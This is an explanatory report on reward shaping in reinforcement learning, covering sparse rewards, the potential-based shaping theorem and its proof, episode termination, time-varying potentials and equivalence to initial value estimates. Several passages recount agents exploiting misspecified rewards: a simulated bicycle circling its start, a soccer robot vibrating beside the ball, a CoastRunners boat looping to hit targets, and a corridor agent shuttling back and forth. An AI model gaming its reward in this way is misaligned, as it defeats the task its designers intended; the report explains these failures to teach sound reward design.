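# Reward shaping and the difficulty of designing intrinsic rewards that track task progress

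## Rewards, shaping terms and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. A designer attaches numerical rewards to outcomes, and the agent adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have used the method to beat champion Go players, control robots, and train language models in the last stages of their development.

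In many tasks, the only natural reward comes when the agent succeeds, so an agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can greatly shorten training, but they can also train the agent to do something other than the task. The agent learns to maximize reward, and a designer who does not know the task well may reward the wrong thing.

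### A robot in a maze

As an example, a robot moves through a maze of square cells with one exit. At each time step, the robot is in a *state*, here the cell it occupies, and takes an *action*, a move north, south, east or west. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The robot then receives a number called the *reward*, which is 1 for the move that reaches the exit and 0 for every other move. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting cell to the exit or to a time limit.

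The agent learns to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Counting from time t, the return is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

A robot receives a reward of 1 at the exit however long it takes, but discounting gives the shorter route a higher return. With γ = 0.9, leaving on the tenth move gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and leaving on the twentieth gives about 0.14.

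This simple reward fails without discounting. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a maze robot that receives 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. After some training, the robot shows no improvement. Every escape earns a return of exactly 1, however long it takes, so the reward does not favor faster escapes. A discount factor below 1 would fix this, as would a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which the chapter describes as a common choice for mazes. Without either change, the return does not depend on the *task metric*, the measure of success the designer has in mind, which here is the time to escape.

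One more concept is necessary for what follows. The *value function* of a policy π gives, for each state s, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

v_π(s) = E_π[ R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + … | S(t) = s ]

Here E_π is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and S(t) is the state at time t. The *optimal* value function assumes the best possible policy. In the maze with γ = 0.9, the cell next to the exit has an optimal value of 1, a cell two moves away has 0.9, a cell three moves away has 0.81, and so on back to the start. A robot could reach the exit by always moving to a cell with a higher value, but an untrained robot does not have these values. Many of the rewards that designers add for progress are in effect guesses at them.

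### Why random exploration rarely finds a sparse reward

A reward that arrives rarely, typically only at success, is *sparse*. Devidze (2024) explains in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent with no reward has no basis for changing its policy, so it keeps acting at random until it happens on a reward by chance.

How long that takes depends on the task. Suppose the only route to the exit is 20 moves long, only one of the four moves in each cell is right, and the robot's battery lasts for exactly 20 moves. A robot that moves at random gets out with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand episodes per second would take about 35 years, on average, to produce the first success.

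The battery makes this a hard case. In a plain corridor 20 steps long, with a closed end behind the robot and no time limit, a robot that steps forward or back at random reaches the exit after roughly 20² = 400 steps, because it can undo its mistakes. The first figure is a better guide to tasks in which a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot arm drops a cup.

Now suppose that the robot in the first maze also receives a small reward after every correct move. It can then learn the correct move in each cell separately, with at most three wrong choices per cell, or 60 in all. Without this reward, it needed around a trillion episodes. A reward that arrives on most steps is called *dense*. To write this one, however, the designer had to know the correct move in every cell.

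A dense reward, meaning one given at every step, can guide the agent before its first success only if it differs between better and worse moves. The reward-design survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid world (a small board of cells on which researchers test algorithms) with a reward of +10 at the goal and −1 in every other cell. Until it reaches the goal, the agent receives −1 at every step, whether it moves toward the goal or away from it.

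Even after an agent finds a reward, it is hard to tell which actions in a long sequence led to it, as Devidze points out. The problem persists despite larger computers and better algorithms. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning. It cites robotic manipulation, where a robot may have to reach for an object, grasp it and place it correctly before anything registers as a success.

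### The shaping term

The standard remedy leaves the task reward in place and adds a second reward to it. In the notation of Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, the agent trains on

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. R is the task reward and F is the *shaping term*. In the maze, F might be a small bonus for each move that brings the robot nearer to the exit. The designer trains the agent on R + F but, as Bahrpeyma stresses, still evaluates it on R alone.

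Researchers do not always agree on what counts as shaping. In their survey, Ibrahim and colleagues first describe it as a change to the reward that speeds up learning without altering the optimal policy. They later describe it as any supplemental reward that makes a problem easier to learn, an idea they trace to animal training. The wider definition is more useful here because the narrower one would exclude most of the known failures. Lidayan and colleagues note that the optimal policies for a shaped task are generally not optimal for the original task.

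Even a small misplaced bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the maze tries to draw the robot toward the exit by adding a bonus b for every step that ends in the cell next to it. A robot in that cell can leave at once and earn 1, or it can bump against a wall indefinitely and collect b at every step, for a return of b + γb + γ²b + …, which equals b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, staying is the better policy whenever b is greater than 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a bonus just over 0.01 is enough. Designers choose a discount factor close to 1 so that distant rewards still count, but this also reduces the bonus needed to make staying the better policy.

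### Two uses of "intrinsic reward"

The term "intrinsic" comes from psychology. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, acting for a specific, expected reward, from intrinsic motivation, acting because one enjoys the activity. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the distinction and now use "intrinsic reward" in a broad and a narrow sense.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, use "intrinsic reward" in the broad sense. The extrinsic reward defines the task, and an intrinsic reward is one that the agent's design adds to it to influence learning. They measure the agent's performance by the extrinsic reward alone. A bonus for approaching the exit of a maze is intrinsic in this sense, although it has nothing to do with enjoyment or curiosity.

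The narrow sense covers only incentives to explore. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divides the most popular of these into rewards for visiting states the agent has rarely seen and rewards for situations whose outcome it predicts badly. Neither kind refers to the exit. Lidayan and colleagues report a similar convention, in which "intrinsic motivation" usually means additions to the reward that would work in any domain, and "reward shaping" means additions written for a particular task.

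They also formally distinguish the two. A shaping term depends only on a single transition, from s through a to s′, while intrinsic motivation may depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. For example, a robot rewarded for visiting new cells gets a bonus on its first visit to a cell and a smaller one, or none, on its fifth, even if the move is the same.

This report uses "intrinsic reward" in the broad sense of Zheng and colleagues, and "curiosity bonus" for rewards for novelty or poor prediction. A "progress signal" is any shaping term or intrinsic reward that a designer intends to rise as the agent gets closer to completing the task. The designer may write it by hand or have an algorithm learn it.

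### Rewarding the goal or the route

Sutton and Barto advise against most such additions. They write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." In their chess example, a program should receive a reward for winning but not for taking pieces or controlling the center of the board. If it were rewarded for captures, it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

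This does not rule out every dense reward. The same chapter gives the example of a walking robot that receives a reward at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. Forward motion is what the designer wants, so the reward is frequent and still describes the goal. Most tasks have no such measure. Nobody can tell from a chess position, or from a half-finished piece of work, how much of the job is done.

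In a footnote, Sutton and Barto suggest putting prior knowledge about the task into the agent's initial policy or initial value function. This is simple in a small maze, where the designer can fill in a table with one estimated value per cell before training starts. But most modern agents store their policies and values in neural networks with many parameters, none of which corresponds to a single cell or chess position. Lidayan and colleagues give this as a reason why designers turn to added rewards. Writing a bonus that rewards a soccer robot for being close to the ball is much easier than building the same knowledge into an untrained network.

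So designers depart from the advice mainly because the alternatives are slow or awkward. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may never reach it within the available training time, and a line of code that rewards progress is quick to add and change. Zheng and colleagues describe reward design as error-prone and typically iterative, with the designer trying a reward, watching what the agent does and trying again.

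### Two demands that can conflict

A progress signal has to speed up learning without changing the goal. Bahrpeyma asks when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original, and when the shaped task is easier to solve. Theorists have answered the first question much better than the second. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a family of shaping terms, called potential-based, that leave the optimal policies unchanged. There is no comparably general account of which terms speed up learning.

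It is easy to design a shaping term that leaves the goal unchanged, or one that guides the robot, if it doesn't have to do both. A shaping term of zero leaves the goal unchanged but gives no guidance. A large bonus beside the exit may bring the robot there quickly and then keep it there. The designer could shrink the bonus until leaving is again the better choice, but many algorithms adjust the policy in proportion to the rewards received, so a smaller bonus also gives weaker guidance.

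A bonus that works well in one task can work against the goal of another. As a comparison for their own method, Zheng and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games with a "live bonus", a constant reward for every time step, on the idea that an agent that survives longer has more chances to score. In the maze, the same bonus would reward the robot for taking longer to find its way.

Zheng and colleagues also question whether a designer should always insist on the second demand. A guarantee about optimal policies matters most for an agent that will find one. Real agents have limited memory, computing power and training data, and in complex tasks they often settle for something worse than the optimum. For such an agent, they argue, a reward that changes the optimal policy may lead to better behavior than one that preserves it. For example, a robot might face a maze with a short route full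 of confusing junctions and a long route that follows the outer wall. A bonus for staying near the wall could make the long route optimal, which changes the goal set by the original reward. But if the robot would never have mastered the short route in the time available, the bonus gets it out of the maze.

This argument gives the designer more freedom but also requires the designer to know more. To use it safely, the designer has to judge what the agent could have learned without the bonus, and whether the behavior the bonus encourages is good enough by the task metric. Potential-based shaping requires different knowledge. According to Devidze, it can be both safe and highly informative, and it is most informative when the designer's guess at the value of each state matches the optimal value function, which the agent was supposed to learn through training.

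## The bicycle that circled its start, and the theorem on safe shaping

The field's standard example of a misleading progress reward is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright while riding it to a target 1,000 meters from the start. One neural network handled balance and another handled steering. A reward for arrival alone would have been far too sparse for an agent that was still learning not to fall.

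In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the other half.

A rough calculation shows why circling could earn more reward than riding straight to the goal. Suppose the reward is one point per meter of approach. The direct ride earns 1,000 points and then ends. A circle of radius r is 2πr meters long and includes 2r meters of approach, so a circling agent earns a point for every 3.14 meters it rides, whatever the radius. After a little over three kilometers it has earned as much as the direct ride, and it can keep earning points.

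Randløv and Alstrøm attributed the circling to the lack of a penalty for moving away from the goal, and the natural fix is to add one. If moving a meter away subtracts as much reward as moving a meter closer adds, a full circle yields no net reward. They went on to solve the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal.

### A soccer robot and a racing boat

Rewards for events can lead to the same mistake as rewards for movement. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount a case from the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, in which a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. Soccer requires touching the ball, but the robot could collect the reward repeatedly without moving the ball anywhere useful.

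OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a third case, a boat race. In the video game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish a course quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

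The theorem of Ng and colleagues would have helped with the bicycle but not, on its own, with the boat, because it protects a task reward that the designer has already written correctly. Randløv and Alstrøm had a clear task, reaching the target, and made their mistake in the reward they added for progress. In the boat race, the points for targets were the only reward. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which fits if the real task reward is one for finishing, as OpenAI intended. But training included no reward for finishing, and a better shaping term would not have added one.

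### A corridor of four cells

Forbes and colleagues write that the bicycle could get infinite reward by circling. That is true only without discounting. With discounting, circling has a finite value, which may be more or less than the value of finishing.

Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues give a small numerical example of this. Four cells in a row lead to a goal, and the agent starts in the first cell. Each move between cells has a reward of −1, and the move from the fourth cell into the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move between cells. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so stepping forward and back earns a total of 1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

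In Klassen's version there is no discounting. Finishing directly earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, while shuttling between two cells earns an unlimited amount. With discounting, the two returns from the first cell are

finish: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

shuttle: 2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, finishing is worth about 103 and shuttling about 51, so the agent should finish. At γ = 0.999, shuttling is better, worth about 501 compared with about 106 for finishing. The two strategies are equal in value at a γ of about 0.995.

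As with the bonus beside the maze exit, a discount factor closer to 1 favors the loop. Shuttling yields half a point per step, so its value rises tenfold, while the value of reaching the goal hardly changes because that reward comes only once.

Even with the lower discount factor, an agent could still get stuck in the shuttle, which it can discover within a few moves, because it has no information about the 103 points until it reaches the goal.

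### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proposed to reward a change in position instead of a movement. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. The shaping term is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works much like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses it as it descends, so it cannot accumulate reward by walking up and down the same slope.

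They proved that, for any potential function, a policy is optimal for the shaped task if and only if it is optimal for the original task. This property, called *policy invariance*, holds even if the potential is a poor guess or points away from the goal. In the classical version of the theorem, the potential depends only on the state, and the designer fixes it before training begins.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping terms along a path. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

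[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), and the two cancel. In the same way, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second bracket cancels against the third. After N steps, only the two ends are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the discounted potential of the current state shrinks to zero over time. The shaped return therefore equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, and the best policy stays the same.

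The argument applies to all policies, not only optimal ones. If one policy is worth 5 points less than another from some starting state in the original task, it is also worth 5 points less from that state in the shaped task. A policy that is close to optimal under the shaped reward is therefore equally close under the task reward, which is useful because agents seldom reach the optimum exactly.

The same subtraction works for individual decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. It satisfies the equation

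Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the average is over the possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the same equation with R + F in place of R and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So the action values of the shaped task are the original ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it doesn't change how the actions in a state rank.

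The result also connects shaping to Sutton and Barto's suggestion to put prior knowledge into the agent's initial value estimates. As Bahrpeyma recounts, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that the two methods are equivalent for an agent that stores one value per state and action in a table. Under Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating Q*, an agent with a potential-based term and a table of zeros behaves exactly like an agent without shaping whose table starts at Φ(s). The proof requires that the agent choose actions by comparing their values, so that adding the same number to all of them makes no difference. It does not extend automatically to agents that store their values in neural networks.

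### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor, the designer can express the same guess about progress by giving the four cells potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0. Without discounting, a forward move between cells still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Stepping forward and back loses 2 points, the same as before the designer added anything.

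Discounting doesn't change this. At γ = 0.99, the move from the first cell to the second earns −1 + 0.99 × 3 = 1.97, and the move back earns −4. The discounted total is 1.97 − 0.99 × 4 = −1.99, the same as in the original task, where the two moves earn −1 − 0.99. The table gives the value of both strategies under each reward, starting from the first cell.

| Reward | Finish, γ = 0.99 | Shuttle, γ = 0.99 | Finish, γ = 0.999 | Shuttle, γ = 0.999 |
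|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 94 | −100 | 97 | −1,000 |
| With +3 per forward move | 103 | 51 | 106 | 501 |
| With potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 | 94 | −100 | 97 | −1,000 |

The first and third rows are identical because the starting cell has a potential of 0. A starting potential of 5 would lower every entry in the third row by 5.

For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the target. This resembles the simple fix of penalizing movement away from the target, but the discount factor γ changes the rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the bicycle stands still 1,000 meters from the target. Its shaping reward is 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000, or 10 points at every step. If it moves 2 meters closer, it receives 11.98 points, and if it moves 2 meters away, it receives 8.02.

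These rewards do not harm the optimal policy, even though they seem to encourage loitering. Standing still forever earns 10 points per step, for a discounted total of 1,000. Riding straight to the target, where the potential is 0, earns the same discounted shaping total. Bahrpeyma therefore corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward under a potential. A loop may earn some, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

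The discount factor in the shaping term has to be the one the agent uses for its return. A designer who leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in effect adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step, which gives the agent a little extra for being in states with high potential. In the corridor, a step forward and a step back would then earn 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03 points of shaping reward. The penalty for moving far exceeds this, but in a task with no such penalty, the agent would have a reason to move back and forth.

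### What the necessity result rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any transformation of the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying by a positive constant "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For any added term that lacks the potential-based form, there is some combination of environment and task reward in which it makes the agent learn the wrong policy, though the same term may be harmless in many other environments.

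The bonus of 3 per forward move is not potential-based, because a forward step and a backward step do not cancel. It is still safe when γ = 0.99 and the goal is worth 100, since finishing remains optimal from every cell. If the goal is worth 40, however, finishing from the first cell earns about 45 while shuttling back and forth earns about 51, so the bonus changes the optimal policy. A designer who knows that the goal is worth 100 can therefore use this bonus, but guaranteeing safety before knowing the rewards and the layout requires a potential-based one.

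The converse depends on a technical assumption about which transitions the environment allows. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Jenner and colleagues with a 2022 version that needs weaker assumptions.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a designer may do when the environment is known. A new reward R′ preserves the optimal policies of a given task if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

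E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in the original task. Here Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value function. The designer may change the rewards freely as long as the originally optimal actions attain the new values and all other actions fall short of them.

This condition covers far more than potential-based terms, including the bonus of 3 in the corridor when the goal is worth 100. But to check it, the designer has to know how the environment responds to each action and which actions are optimal. Anyone who knew that could write down the policy without training an agent. Potential-based shaping is useful because its guarantee holds without that knowledge.

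Fewer changes to the reward are safe for an agent that picks actions partly at random but favors those with higher values. Skalse and colleagues studied a standard model of such an agent, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its advantage over the alternatives. Only two kinds of change to the reward leave this agent's behavior exactly the same. One is potential-based shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Even doubling every reward changes the behavior, because it widens the gaps between the actions' values.

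### Where an episode ends

The proof above assumed a path that continues forever. Most training runs use episodes that end, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this term depends on where the episode ends, which depends on the agent's actions. The term can therefore change the optimal policy.

In an example from the same paper, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can move to either of two goals, and each ends the episode. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, however, the first goal gives 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as nearly every discount factor in use is.

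The theorem's proof is still correct for a process that continues forever. If the agent stayed in the first goal after reaching it, it would receive a shaping reward of γ × 1,000 − 1,000 at every later step, and these losses would eventually cancel the gain from entering. But training programs normally end an episode at the goal, so the agent keeps the gain and never incurs the losses.

Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, so none is left over. In the two-goal example, the first goal then gives a reward of 0 and the second gives 100. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final move instead, but this doesn't work in general, because a designer could place the same misleading potentials on the states just before the two goals. The agent would then receive the difference one move earlier.

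In the corridor, the agent gains shaping rewards as it moves through cells with potentials of 3, 6 and 9, then loses 9 on entering the goal, whose potential is set to zero. The last move therefore earns 91 instead of 100. This deduction makes the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every route, including routes that end somewhere else. A designer watching the rewards might well mistake it for a bug and remove it.

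The potential at the end of an episode can sometimes be a fixed value other than zero. Klassen's version of the corridor gives the goal a potential of 9, so that the last move still earns the full 100. This adds 9 points to every episode and favors no policy over another, because there is no discounting and every episode ends at the same goal. With discounting, it would add 9γᴺ to an episode of N steps, which is more for shorter episodes. A positive final potential would then reward the agent for stopping early, and a negative one would reward it for stopping late. A final potential of zero avoids this problem, and Skalse and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a potential function.

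A constant bonus for every time step, such as the "live bonus" that Zheng and colleagues tried on Atari games, shows why this condition can matter. A bonus of c per step is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ), since γΦ − Φ then equals c. In a task that never ends, the bonus is therefore potential-based and harmless. In a maze, the exit must have a potential of 0, so the final move would need a bonus of c/(1 − γ), which equals the total discounted bonus the robot would collect by staying inside forever. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.02, this final bonus is 2 points. If the designer omits it and the exit is worth 1, the robot gets more reward by staying in the maze.

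The condition also applies to time limits. Many experiments end an episode after a set number of steps, wherever the agent is. Grześ notes that the state at the cutoff then counts as terminal for that episode, so its potential must be zero there, even though the same state keeps its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it in another episode. Without this correction, the agent has an incentive to be in a high-potential state when time runs out.

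### Potentials that change during training

The classical theorem assumes that the designer chooses the potential in advance. Designers often want to revise it as they or the agent learn more about the task, and several methods generate it automatically from the agent's experience. Some researchers had held that the agent's policy could settle only after the potential had. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. They let the potential depend on the time t as well as the state, and defined the shaping term as

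F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in state s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The sum along a path collapses as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀), which is the same for every policy. The potential may keep changing for as long as training lasts. To demonstrate this, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents potentials that varied at random and never stabilized.

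The time labels are essential to the proof because the potential added when the agent enters a state must equal the potential subtracted when it leaves. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a cell has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives, and the designer lowers it to 1 before the agent moves on. Devlin and Kudenko's formula subtracts 3 when the agent leaves. A program that looks up the current potential of both states at each move would subtract only 1, leaving the agent with 2 points unrelated to the task.

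This mistake is easy to make with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both with the current potential, each stored move has a valid shaping term for a fixed potential. The agent then faces a series of tasks with slightly different shaping but the same optimal policies, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its learning will be stable.

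Bahrpeyma also interprets Devlin and Kudenko's result more narrowly when the potential depends on the agent itself, for example on its current value estimates. The guarantee then applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes those estimates, and it does not automatically carry over to the original task. A potential that follows a schedule set in advance does not have this problem.

Changing the potential during training also breaks the equivalence with initial values, because a table of starting values can represent the initial potential but not later revisions to it. Devlin and Kudenko regard this as an advantage, because a designer can keep influencing where the agent explores without altering its goal.

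When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping guarantees that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, some much better for the agents than others, and shaping can change which one the agents reach because it changes how they explore.

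Other extensions have proved less secure. Forbes and colleagues trace the history of potentials that depend on both the state and the action, which would let a designer recommend particular moves. Wiewiora and colleagues introduced the idea in 2003. With these potentials, the sum along a path leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action, so they required the agent to add the potential back when comparing actions. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues combined such potentials with Devlin and Kudenko's time-varying ones, in a method meant to convert any ordinary shaping term into a safe one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of an episode. Their replacement gradually reduces the weight of the shaping term to zero during training. This protects the optimal policy but, as Forbes and colleagues observe,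 does so by removing the guidance from part of the training.

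## Why a good progress signal requires knowledge of the task

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever potential the designer chooses, but a potential based on a bad guess about progress can make training slower than it would be without shaping. To speed up training, the designer has to base the potential on something true about the task that the agent has not yet learned.

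### The ideal potential

According to Ng and colleagues, the optimal value function would itself make an excellent potential. Write V*(s) for the optimal value of state s. If Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The average reward for a single action is zero if that action is the best one and negative otherwise, so the agent no longer has to look ahead to tell whether it chose correctly.

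In the corridor of four cells, each move between cells gives a reward of −1 and the move into the goal gives 100, so the optimal values without discounting are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these values as potentials, the shaped reward is −1 + 1 = 0 for a forward move between cells, −1 − 1 = −2 for a backward move, and 100 − 100 = 0 for the move into the goal. An agent can learn from these rewards which way to go before it has ever reached the goal.

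In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) makes the same point about value iteration, which computes the value of every state by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that can follow. The algorithm normally starts with every value at zero, and the reward at the goal takes many rounds to spread back to distant states. With V* as the potential, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, so the starting values are already correct and the algorithm finishes in one round.

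Finding V* requires solving the task. For the corridor, this takes simple arithmetic. For a robot arm, a designer who could write down V* and predict the effect of each action could choose the best actions directly, without training. A potential written by hand is therefore an estimate of a V* that the designer does not know. In practice, the designer needs to know how rough this estimate can be before it stops helping.

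### A grid and a set of flags

Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates in two small experiments. In one, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and receives −1 per step, without discounting. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential is

Φ₀(s) = −(grid distance from s to the goal) / 0.8

The grid distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between two cells. Dividing by 0.8 accounts for the moves that go in a random direction. In the open part of the grid, a random move is as likely to bring the agent closer to the goal as farther away, so an agent that always tries to move toward the goal gains 0.8 cells per step on average. From 10 cells away it needs about 12.5 steps, so the potential there is −12.5.

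Ng and colleagues also tried half this potential, which is a poor estimate of the number of steps. The table shows how each version changes the average reward for one move from a cell away from the edges and outside the goal's row and column.

| Potential | Choosing a direction toward the goal | Choosing a direction away from it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| ½Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
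| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The full potential gives the agent almost everything it needs, and half of it still separates good moves from bad, so the designer can badly misjudge how long the journey takes and still provide a useful signal. A designer who forgot that moves can go astray would leave out the division by 0.8, and the difference between good and bad moves would shrink only from 2 to 1.6.

Errors about the goal's position are more serious. If the designer measured distance to the starting corner by mistake, moves toward the real goal would earn −2 on average and moves away from it would earn 0. The formula also assumes a grid without walls. In a maze, the cell nearest the exit by grid distance may be in a dead end.

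The other experiment added numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. Counting the goal, there were five subgoals. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 treats the agent as being halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, to −28, −20, −12 and −4.

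This potential uses the number of flags and the order in which the agent must collect them, and it treats the flags as evenly spaced along the route. An agent that picks them up in the wrong order gains nothing. The potential is the same in every cell between one flag and the next, so it doesn't help the agent find a flag it has never reached. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate and reported that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can shorten learning substantially.

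Both experiments used small worlds that the researchers had designed, so the researchers knew where the goal was, how often moves failed and which flag came next. The results show that approximate knowledge of the task is enough to help, but they don't show that designers of harder tasks will have it.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

Potential-based shaping helps an agent learn in the same way that good initial value estimates do. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this by comparing two Q-learning agents that have the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values.

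After a move from s to s′ with a task reward of r, Q-learning changes the entry for the action taken by a fixed fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The agent with shaping receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which adds that amount to its error. The agent without shaping has the same amount added to its error by the values in its table. All its entries for s′ are higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to the error, and its entry for the move from s is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The errors are equal, so both tables change by the same amount and still differ by Φ. The same argument applies to every later move.

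In the corridor with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, both agents compute the same error for a move from the second cell to the third. The shaped agent, with a table of zeros, computes −1 + 3 = 2. The other agent has entries of 3 for the second cell and 6 for the third, and computes −1 + 6 − 3 = 2.

Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that update each estimate using the next one. For an agent that keeps a table of value estimates, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates instead of shaping the rewards. The proof also means that potential-based shaping adds no information beyond the designer's own estimates, so a designer who could not choose sensible initial values could not write a useful potential either.

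Bad starting values can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks in which the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial values are too low, the time to reach the goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but if they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially. An agent with values that are too high keeps finding that actions are worse than its table predicted, so it tries others. An agent with values that are too low may settle on the first action that is better than predicted. The halved potential in the grid is the safer kind of error, because it underestimates the number of steps left and so rates every cell too highly.

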